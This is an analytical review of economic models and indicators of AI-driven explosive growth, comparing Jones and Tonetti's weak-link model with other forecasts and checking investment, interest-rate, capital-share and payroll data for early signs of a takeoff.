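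In Jones and Tonetti's model, when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, people become 0.5 per cent better at each task and machines become 4.1 per cent better. They chose the figure for people by introspection, and the gap of 3.6 points comes from their historical accounts. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research.

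Jones and Tonetti fit the relative difficulty of tasks to the automated share and the capital share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. Nobody can infer from such data how machines would perform at tasks not yet automated, so they try three assumptions about those tasks. In one, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks. In another, machines take over the last task on a definite date. In the baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

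### A slow future and a fast one

The first calibration assumes that AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income is 3 per cent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 per cent above it in 2060.

Over the first twenty years, that is about 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth over a decade. Acemoglu's is less than 0.1 points and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's is 0.7, so Jones and Tonetti's slow case is closer to Acemoglu's.

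Some of this modest acceleration does not come from the flywheel. The historical accounts leave an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 per cent a year, which Jones and Tonetti assume fades slowly to zero. Once the drag is gone, growth is at least 0.6 percentage points higher, which is as much as the entire rise they project by 2075.

The second calibration assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, gaining 9.5 points a year on people instead of 3.6. The automation rate then starts at about 4 per cent and growth at 4.2 per cent a year. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040, when income is 2.4 times its old trend. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, but the model allows it because it leaves out land and other fixed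 inputs.

The dates in the fast case are already too early. The simulation begins in 2020, so growth should now exceed 5 per cent, but American productivity rose by only 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The result is more useful when read as a delay of about forty years from whenever machines everywhere start to improve as computers have.

The numbers also differ between drafts. In slides from May 2026, Jones puts growth in the fast case at 13 per cent in 2040, but the slow case has barely changed.

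### Different endings, the same 75 years

In the slow case, Jones and Tonetti find that three growth paths with very different endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, which is the most important result for anyone hoping for a warning. If machines eventually do everything, the capital share goes to 100 per cent and growth explodes. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks for good, the capital share falls to zero and growth drops to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline, the capital share settles near 36 per cent while growth keeps rising.

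On these estimates, people still do about 19 per cent of tasks. Whether machines can ever do the last 3 per cent makes no difference to output until they have taken over most of the rest of people's tasks. If machines took over a constant 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would take about 109 years to fall from 19 to 3 per cent. In the simulation it falls somewhat faster because automation speeds up. Until then, an economist with perfect statistics could measure the acceleration but could not tell whether machines would eventually do the last 3 per cent.

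Even the acceleration would be hard to notice. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, American productivity growth was almost one percentage point lower in 1987–2017 than in 1947–1987. A rise of half a point spread over fifty years could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size.

The 75 years depend on Jones and Tonetti's choice to give all three paths the same history and let them differ only at the far end of the list of tasks. If people were going to keep 10 per cent of tasks instead of 3, the path to stagnation would diverge from the others decades sooner. In the computer calibration, too, the paths must diverge before 2060, because two of them have reached infinity by then.

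### How close the economy is to an explosion

Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on how strongly output feeds into ideas and ideas feed back into output. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback with a number, Φ.

While the capital share is stable, ideas raise output per person in two ways. People get better at their tasks, at the rate g_H, and automation adds x/(1−ε), where x is again the automation rate and ε the elasticity across tasks. Growth in total output, g_Y, is what pays for the ideas. Dividing the result by what paid for it gives

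Φ ≈ [g_H + x/(1−ε)] / g_Y

If total output grows by 1 per cent, the ideas it funds therefore raise output per person by Φ per cent. Total output is output per person multiplied by population, so with population growing at rate n, output per person must grow at g = Φ × (g + n), or

g = Φn / (1−Φ)

Growth settles at this rate if Φ is below one, but if Φ is above one, each round of growth leads to a larger one and growth becomes explosive even with a constant population.

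In the calibration, total output grows by 3 per cent a year, with 2 per cent from growth per person and 1 per cent from population. With an ε of 0.3, Φ for private business is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. At the computer industry's automation rate of 4 per cent, Φ is about 2. Jones and Tonetti's more exact values are 0.95 and 2.06. With a Φ of 0.95, growth per person eventually reaches 19 per cent a year, though the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

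Private business sits so close to the threshold that small changes in the inputs decide the outcome. These figures use the approximate formula and keep people's improvement at 0.5 per cent a year:

| Elasticity across tasks (ε) | Automation rate | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.88 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.98 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 1.07 | explosive |
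| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.30 | explosive |

At an ε of 0.3, the threshold is an automation rate of 1.75 per cent, and the estimated rate is 1.7 per cent. Rounding in the automated shares alone could put the true rate on either side of the threshold. The March draft reports a long-run capital share of 36 per cent, but its formula gives 41 per cent with the parameters it lists, which would put Φ at about 1.1. The historical record therefore cannot show whether continued automation of the kind seen so far would end in an explosion.

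The same record is more informative about speed. Moving the economy across the threshold for an explosion completely changed the projections for the distant future but had little effect on those for the next forty years. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an ε of 0.5 and concluded that returns were strong enough for an explosion. Yet projected income was 4 per cent above trend in 2040 and 19 per cent above it in 2060, compared with 3 and 13 per cent in the March draft. At a seminar in February, they estimated that income would become infinite in about two centuries if machines eventually do everything.

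Weak links slow the fast case as well. In a simple economy whose growth rate rises with its size, the time to infinite income is 1/[(Φ−1) × initial growth], or 23 years with a Φ of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 per cent. The full simulation takes about forty years, because the tasks people still do limit production until machines take them over.

### The arithmetic of weak links

Jones and Tonetti also ask a simpler question, which needs no simulation. Suppose machines became infinitely productive overnight at tasks that account for a fraction c of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

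[1/(1−c)]^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise output by 2 per cent if ε is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They take this to be half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP, or one third of GDP. With ε at 0.3, making such work unlimited and free would multiply output by 1.5^0.43, a gain of about 19 per cent (their draft gives 18).

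According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones calculates in his published article that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 per cent even if it made up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when ε is 0.2. When ε is 0.3, the gain would be 35 per cent.

These are surprisingly small gains from infinite productivity, and part of the reason is the phrase "nothing else changed". The accountants and programmers whom machines replace do no other work in this calculation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against rapid growth, displaced inputs move to the tasks that remain, which changes the exponent from ε/(1−ε) to 1/(1−ε). For the same third of GDP, the two formulas give these gains in output:

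| Elasticity across tasks (ε) | Displaced workers do nothing else | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The right-hand column is too optimistic, because it assumes that a displaced accountant can do any remaining job as well as the people or machines already doing it. But the left-hand column is too pessimistic for anything except the first few years. (The simulations let workers move between tasks, so this objection does not apply to them.)

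The difference grows with the extent of automation. If machines take over 90 per cent of tasks and ε is 0.5, output rises tenfold under the first formula and a hundredfold under the second. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore argue that a takeoff could happen while people still do a tenth of the work. A hundredfold rise within 17 years would mean growth of more than 30 per cent a year, which is their definition of explosive growth. The same rise over a century would mean growth of less than 5 per cent a year. They also point out that these formulas overstate the rise in output by assuming infinite productivity. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as people do now, output could rise no more than tenfold even with every task automated.

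### Objections to fitting the model to the past

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the blogger Dominic Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is particular to AI. Coey writes that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, so it is a reasonable guide to past automation but will not persuade anyone who thinks the last few years have brought fundamentally new information. The model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves tractors. Researchers in it cannot aim their work at the weak links, where the rewards would be greatest. It also keeps λ and φ at their historical values, although AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work.

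The last point may be the most damaging. If φ rose from −2 to −1, ideas would still get harder to find, but Φ for private business would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4.

Jones and Tonetti answer with their second calibration, the fast case, which they describe as a break with the past. They regard the two cases as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. The fast case is only a partial answer, because it changes how quickly machines improve but leaves the hardest tasks hard. Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that the economy can expand through investment. This would make less difference in Jones and Tonetti's framework than it seems to, because a digital worker is a new way to do an old task and so has the same effect as a better machine. It would matter only if digital workers could do tasks that other machines cannot. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier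 to suggest than to build.

Another disagreement is over the elasticity across tasks, for which most models of AI and growth use a value higher than 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the usual range at 0.5 to 0.67 and reports that *GATE*, a model from the research group Epoch AI, uses 0.61 with an upper bound of 0.83. These values come from estimates of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti reply that such estimates give only an upper limit for this elasticity, and that computers' falling share of income is evidence for a low value.

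Their reply works better for the next decade than for the next fifty years. The elasticity across tasks describes how far a business can make up for a shortage of one step by doing more of another, and over decades the business can redesign the whole process. A shop that cannot find enough cashiers may at first have longer queues, but it can later become a warehouse that delivers. Long-run estimates of σ exceed short-run ones, and the same could be true of ε. But as the two drafts show, a higher elasticity has little effect on growth before 2060 if automation continues at its historical pace.

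The remaining difference is the automation rate. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest case, and attributes almost all of the difference to when robots will match a typical person at general labour. He expects this around the end of this decade, and thinks the slow calibration implies the 2040s or later. He argues that AI already learns well enough to control such robots, so the main constraint is now fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Once the weak links are things like energy instead of human labour, the elasticity between human and automated tasks no longer matters.

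Bayesian Investor also thinks that Jones's model would produce much the same forecast if given these dates. That seems right, so the dispute is mainly about engineering. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some kinds of work for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The evidence against this is that AI systems are completing ever longer computer tasks, a trend that Bayesian Investor expects to extend to physical work.

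Jones points to past predictions of this kind. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since the 2005 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Both cases involved systems built for one purpose, so they are weaker evidence about a machine that can also learn the rest of the job. But they do show that people who judge by the most impressive task tend to underestimate how long the others will take to automate.

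### Models built around feedback loops

The research described so far treats AI as another product of a general stock of ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the economy into sectors, with research in each helping the others. Better AI software speeds up research on chips, better chips run more AI, and higher output pays for more of both. Growth explodes if the combined effect of these feedback loops outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

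Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating only 13 per cent of workers' tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8 per cent would double long-run growth. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished slowly. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. If software research were fully automated, along with 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, income in their model would become infinite within six years.

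Davidson and colleagues differ from Jones and Tonetti mostly because they combine tasks with a Cobb–Douglas function. This sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one, so no task can hold back the rest. If tasks are complements, the value of what each AI worker adds falls as their number grows, and the boost fades.

Past automation is evidence against using the 13 per cent figure without that correction. At Jones and Tonetti's rate, American business has automated 13 per cent of its remaining tasks about every eight years since 1950, without explosive growth.

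Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but show that growth can still explode if new tasks are automated fast enough to offset them. They differ less from Jones and Tonetti than *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, suggests when it contrasts the two. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes despite weak links when automation proceeds at the computer industry's pace. Davidson and colleagues add a reason why automation might become that fast, which is that AI research can speed itself up before the rest of the economy has changed much.

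Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps the weak links but models the automation rate instead of taking it from history. The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing power available to train and run it, adjusted for better algorithms. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and AI research to maximise the value people get from consumption over time. Automation raises output, which pays for more computing power and hence more automation. If investment in AI surges, so does the automation rate, whereas Jones and Tonetti's economy always spends the same fraction of its output on research.

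The planner normally foresees the whole future correctly, which favours early and heavy investment, though users can add uncertainty or make the planner undervalue research. *GATE* also ignores shortages of training data and the appearance of new tasks, both of which could slow automation. On the other hand, it leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI. Users have to supply an estimate of the computing power needed for full automation, which they cannot infer from past automation. The model is good for working out what an estimate implies, but it gives little help in choosing one.

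Erdil and Besiroglu rely even less on the history of automation. They ask what would happen once AI could replace workers generally, and their answer depends mainly on the price of a digital worker. Ignoring depreciation and technical progress, they find that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

cost of a digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the fraction of output that people save. If running AI takes as much computation as their central estimate for a human brain, a digital worker cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough. With a high estimate for the brain the cost is ten times as large, and people would have to save their entire income. Hardware prices were halving roughly every 2.5 years, however, and at that pace they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

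A $15,000 machine that does an average American's job would pay for itself very quickly, whereas the perfect substitutes in the earlier example economy did not produce enough to cover their own upkeep. The $15,000 estimate covers computation but not a robot's body, and an industrial welding robot alone cost around $100,000. If machines wore out at 30 per cent a year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40 per cent.

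Technical progress strengthens Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth. If AI can replace all labour, so that output is A × K^β, and ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, growth accelerates without limit for any β above 0.68. That leaves room for substantial diminishing returns to capital. Growth behaves similarly in Jones and Tonetti's model once the last weak link is automated, though they disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about how long that takes. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even, and say that regulation, scarce energy and the pace of automation are among the things that could prevent it.

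## Do current indicators show a takeoff approaching?

If computers are gradually replacing labour as Nordhaus modelled, growth, income shares and the make-up of the capital stock should begin to change decades before growth explodes. Nordhaus turned these predictions into six tests and applied them to the United States. Researchers at Stanford now run a tracker based partly on his tests, and other economists look for early signs in investment, interest rates and payrolls.

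### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus dates the takeoff from when output grows by more than 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income is about 80 per cent. The results below come from his January 2017 draft, in which most of the data end between 2012 and 2015. The paper published in 2021 has the same six tests and the same conclusion, that a takeoff is not near.

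| Sign of an approaching takeoff | Finding for the United States | Result | Time to takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ above one | Too close to one to tell | Ambiguous | – |
| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | – |
| Rising capital share | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Negative | – |
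| Rising share of information capital | Up, mainly because of intellectual property such as software | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative | – |

Nordhaus regards σ as critical but writes that on this point "the data speak softly if at all". Accelerating productivity is the most direct sign of a takeoff, though many things besides AI could cause it.

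The test for missing productivity addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics overlook an explosion of productivity from apps and devices. Suppose a haulage firm buys a navigation system that is much better than the statistics indicate. The firm delivers more goods with what look like the same inputs, so the unrecorded improvement appears as TFP growth in haulage. Nordhaus looked for such gains in industries that use information technology and found no general rise. The test cannot detect improvements in consumer products such as mobile phones, and Nordhaus accepts that the statistics understate some of these improvements.

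The date for the capital share comes from a linear extrapolation, in which the share starts at roughly 40 per cent in 2015, rises by 0.47 points a year and reaches 80 per cent around 2100. Nordhaus allows a margin of 20 years either way. Current figures give almost the same date. On the official series, capital's share of non-farm business output rose from about 36 per cent in 2000 to 47.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 80 per cent shortly after 2100.

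Extrapolating the capital share in a straight line probably gives too late a date for the takeoff. In the example economy used earlier, with Nordhaus's rates, a line through the first 25 years of the capital share reaches 80 per cent after 70 years, but growth passes 20 per cent after little more than 50. Subtracting two decades from the estimate would still leave the takeoff more than half a century away, provided the trend continues.

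The six tests also provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. One participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, reduces them to two observations: productivity is not accelerating, and the trends in capital and information technology would take a century or more. The participant also argues that periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, so decades of slow growth are a reason to add at least 20 to 40 years to a projection like Roodman's.

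Nordhaus separately checked whether consumers could speed up growth by shifting their spending towards the goods that technology makes cheaper. Among 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, those with fast-falling prices instead lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Digital goods and services were a partial exception, since their share rose as their prices fell. Weak links would produce this overall pattern, though the effect is small.

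Trammell and Korinek reported in September 2025 that Nordhaus's conclusions still held when the analysis was updated to 2025. They considered the rise in the capital share modest and easy to explain by causes other than AI. Their claim rests on work in progress by one of them, and Trammell is also on the team behind the Stanford tracker, so the update and the tracker are not independent checks on each other.

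### The Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes a tracker that follows 12 American data series. The lab defines "transformation" as explosive growth driven by AI, in which capital replaces labour well enough for capital accumulation to drive growth on its own.

The lab keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It leaves out σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret, even though the lab defines transformation largely by a condition on σ. It also leaves out unmeasured productivity because it lacks a regular data source, but it plans to add a measure from another of its projects.

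The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. Some kinds of capital may multiply before they raise output much, but once accumulation drives growth, each unit of capital should produce more and more. The disagreement with Nordhaus is partly about how to measure capital. In the example economy with his rates, if machines are counted by what they cost, capital falls from three years of output to about one after half a century. If they are counted by what they can do, as Nordhaus does, the ratio rises about fiftyfold. Official statistics only partly adjust for quality, so leaving the ratio out seems sensible.

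In place of the dropped tests, the lab added output growth, labour productivity, interest rates, energy use and two measures of how much labour remains in supply chains. On 1 July 2026 the readings were as follows:

| Evidence of transformation | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
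| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; both supply-chain measures |
| Contradictory | None |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed seven neutral and three mild readings in May. The only change since then is in the real interest rate, which moved from neutral to mild, so six readings are now neutral and four are mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in these results.

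### What counts as strong evidence

To classify a series, the lab first fits a straight trend to it, usually for 1997 to 2019, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last. (It converts each share s into ln[s/(1−s)], which has no upper or lower limit.) It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and the series has only fluctuated around its 2010 level. The lab classes the evidence as strong if the series' actual average over the latest year is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values, mild if it is between the 80th and 95th, contradictory if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise. The lab has promised a working paper describing the method more fully.

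The choice of 2010 matters a great deal. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points every year since 1997 and typically strays about 1.5 points from its trend. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level, more than three times the typical deviation, so it counts as strong evidence. But it was already high enough to count by about 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the lab had extended the old trend past 2010 instead of holding it flat, the 2026 reading would be exactly on trend.

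The lab made this choice deliberately, so that a persistent trend would count as evidence and a series that had been falling would have to regain lost ground before it qualified. This is reasonable if a takeoff would come at the end of a long, gradual process, because that process has to continue for the takeoff to happen. But the trend would also persist if capital kept slowly replacing labour for another century without a takeoff.

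Both strong readings are trends of this kind. The lab describes both series as continuing upwards "without signs of abatement", and both were rising before modern AI. The causes of the higher capital share are disputed. Software and research have been a growing part of business assets for decades, and they include payroll systems and drug trials as well as language models. Nordhaus marked essentially the same two signs as positive, since intellectual property accounted for most of the rise he measured in the share of information capital. The strong readings therefore add little to what he found with data that ended a decade earlier.

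The mild readings are more informative. Six of the 12 series are mild or strong and none is contradictory. If all 12 had merely fluctuated around their 2010 levels, about seven would be neutral, two or three contradictory and two or three mild or strong. The actual result would be unlikely by chance if the series were independent, but three of the six mild or strong series concern software or computers and overlap, and two are the old trends just described. The changes in information-processing equipment and electricity generation fit the recent construction of data centres best. But equipment has only returned to its share of the early 2000s, and the lab calls the change in electricity generation a slight uptick.

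### Machines that build machines

The supply-chain measures show who ultimately receives the money a customer spends on a product. Suppose a firm sells a computer for £100. It pays £25 in wages, keeps £25 for the owners of its factory and spends £50 on chips. Within the firm, capital and labour receive equal shares. But the chip maker also has workers, owners and suppliers. If 80 per cent of the £50 spent on chips goes to owners of capital along the supply chain, capital receives £25 + £40 = £65, or 65 per cent of the computer's price.

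The lab calls this the network-adjusted capital share. For a product j it can be written as

N_j = k_j + Σ_i a_ij N_i

where k_j is the fraction of the price that goes to the owners of the firm's own capital, and a_ij the fraction that the firm spends on input i. Since every N depends on the others, one has to solve the equations for all products together.

If N is close to 100 per cent for a type of machine, hardly anyone receives wages at any stage of its production. Machines extract the materials, make the parts, build the factories and assemble the product. If the product is itself the machinery needed for these steps, its owners can use it to build more machines, and use those to build still more, without waiting for the workforce to grow. The lab calls a share of 100 per cent a full self-replication loop.

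The network-adjusted capital share for electronics covers a case that Nordhaus's tests may miss. In Trammell and Korinek's exceptional case, machines can build other machines but cannot easily replace people in making consumer goods, so the economy-wide capital share may give no useful signal. The electronics share should still rise, probably before output does, because the supply chain has to lose most of its workers before machines can build more machines without people.

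The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any sector is also flat, and below its peak earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek likewise found little sign of an explosion led by capital goods when they examined the supply chains for robots and computers. This seems to be better evidence against an imminent takeoff of this kind than steady output growth, which we would expect until a late stage anyway.

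The network-adjusted capital share is not a conclusive indicator, partly because capital income includes monopoly profits. A chip company that raised its prices would push up the share without automating anything. A share of 95 per cent would not guarantee a takeoff either. If the other 5 per cent went to irreplaceable engineers, production could not grow tenfold without more of them, and their pay would make up a larger part of the price as firms competed to hire them.

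Rapid growth in demand has so far made some inputs to data centres scarcer. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that prices have risen for memory chips and other direct inputs. If the supply chain could copy itself cheaply, output would presumably have risen more and prices less.

### Computers' share of income and the investment boom

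In Nordhaus's model, information capital earns a growing share of income as the takeoff approaches. But according to Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers' share of income in American private business has fallen since 2000. The tracker's mild reading for information-processing equipment does not contradict this, because it compares the value of that equipment with the value of other equipment, such as lorries and machine tools, whereas the income share compares what computers earn with all income. The equipment share also fell between 2000 and 2015 before recovering.

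Investment in AI may soon reverse the decline in the income share. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| Relative to American GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

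The totals include spending abroad and some on warehouses and offices, so the percentages are approximate. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, because none of the firms had issued formal guidance for that year. For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP during the boom of the late 1990s.

Computers' share of income offers a clearer and earlier test than most other indicators, because chips and servers last only a few years and have to earn back their cost quickly. If firms kept spending 3 per cent of GDP a year on data centres, the centres would eventually need to earn at least that much each year after paying for staff and electricity. Some of the money would come from customers abroad, but if investment stays anywhere near the forecasts, either computers' share of income will rise noticeably within several years or investors will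 lose a great deal of money.

Wachter and Wachter try to infer from AI investment how productive AI must have become. In their model, the capital an AI firm wants is proportional to its productivity. They assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, and find that the spending projected for 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. That increase alone adds about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Spread over four years, this is more than a percentage point of extra growth a year, which is well above Jones and Tonetti's slow projection but far short of a takeoff.

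The paper's more dramatic results depend on further booms. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 per cent chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years. This gives a one in four chance of two more booms, after which AI firms would be about 20 times as productive as before the first. Across the scenarios, the addition to GDP by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, and AI's share of the economy from 8 to 39 per cent. But the 50 per cent figure represents maximal uncertainty and was not estimated from the investment figures, so only the lower end of the range follows fairly directly from what firms are spending.

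Even the lower end depends on the firms being right. Telecommunications companies made a similar bet in the 1990s, and many lost it. A firm might also build data centres mainly to keep customers from going to a rival, in which case its spending would be weaker evidence of AI's productivity. The investment boom is good evidence of what a few well-informed companies expect, but so far it is weaker evidence of AI's effect on output.

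### Interest rates

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Chow and colleagues formalised this argument in 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites their work as a reason to track interest rates. In the standard model of saving,

r = ρ + ηg

where r is the real interest rate, g the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and η a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1 per cent and η at one, growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent an interest rate of 21 per cent.

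If investors expect a takeoff, long-term interest rates should rise before growth does, and earlier than any other series in the tracker. If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 20 per cent in five years, the yield on a ten-year bond would rise by about nine percentage points today. The lab uses yields on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, and finds them elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution".

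This shows that investors are not confident of a takeoff within ten years, but they could still think one quite possible. If they gave the same jump in growth only a one-in-ten chance, the ten-year yield in the standard model would rise by about 0.6 points, because the bond is worth most to people in the likely case where the jump does not happen. A change in government borrowing could easily move the yield as much.

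Wachter and Wachter obtain a similar result. In their model, the prospect of further booms raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about the future makes safe assets more attractive. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. The tracker's mild reading is therefore compatible with investors who take a takeoff seriously but consider it unlikely, and with investors who have hardly thought about it. Bond yields also reflect only investors' beliefs, which could be mistaken.

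### Jobs and pay

National averages may be slow to show automation that starts in a few occupations, just as the total number of horses didn't show that they were disappearing from London's buses. So far the averages show little sign of it. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the American labour market are small and mixed, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent improvement in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

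The most detailed evidence of no effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) links large surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in the exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, workers reported benefits, and new tasks related to AI were widespread. Yet pay and recorded hours did not change measurably for individual workers or for workplaces, and the estimates exclude effects larger than 2 per cent after two years. Workers did switch occupations and reorganise their tasks, so the automated share, β, could be rising without a visible change in wages or hours. However, the study concerns chatbots, so it is weaker evidence about AI agents that complete whole pieces of work.

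American payrolls show a clearer pattern among the young. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP, and ranks more than 730 occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. These are the annual growth rates of employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022:

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
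| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

The difference for the young workers adds up to about 18 per cent over the period to April 2026. In the August revision of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19 per cent and say it has widened since their first results a year earlier. Young software developers and customer service workers have fared worst, while employment of young home health aides has grown.

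How people use AI also seems to matter. The lab combined its payroll data with figures from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its models. Young workers' employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks to AI. Their employment had no clear relationship with how often people used AI as a collaborator. This is consistent with AI replacing labour in particular tasks, though occupations that suit delegation may differ in other ways.

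Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after accounting for interest rates and remote work and excluding technology firms. But a study by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, included in the lab's literature review, finds that exposure to remote work can explain a similar fall in junior hiring. Another study in the review finds that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard saw the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If chatbots were the main cause, the firms that promoted them should have cut back most. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, however, find that junior employment fell sharply in American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not.

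AI probably caused part of the gap, but the gap is still small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the lab's sample in November 2022, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38 per cent of all jobs. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19 per cent shortfall among those in the most exposed jobs would amount to about half a per cent of total employment. Even if AI had caused all of it, a change of that size over three and a half years would be hard to detect in the labour share or in productivity growth.

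## Could a takeoff come without a warning in these data?

The absence of a warning in these data is reassuring only if a takeoff would produce one, and that depends on what AI automates first. In a production-first takeoff, machines take over most of the work of making goods and services. In a research-first takeoff, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and the results reach the rest of the economy later.

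A production-first takeoff should usually show up in these data years ahead. Firms have to buy the machines, so investment rises, and the machines' owners receive income that used to go to workers. In the example economy with Nordhaus's rates, the capital share climbs for about five decades before growth passes 20 per cent. The main exception is the model in which robots are not yet worth building, because its data look normal until the threshold at which they are.

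Trammell and Korinek write that theory predicts "minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators" for a research-first takeoff. They conclude that the lack of visible effects today does not rule out a dramatic change soon.

### Why automated research would leave few traces

AI research employs very few people. Suppose AI companies have 10,000 researchers who earn $1 million each, and AI replaces all of them. Their pay adds up to $10 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of American GDP. The labour share would therefore fall by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is less than its ordinary quarterly fluctuations.

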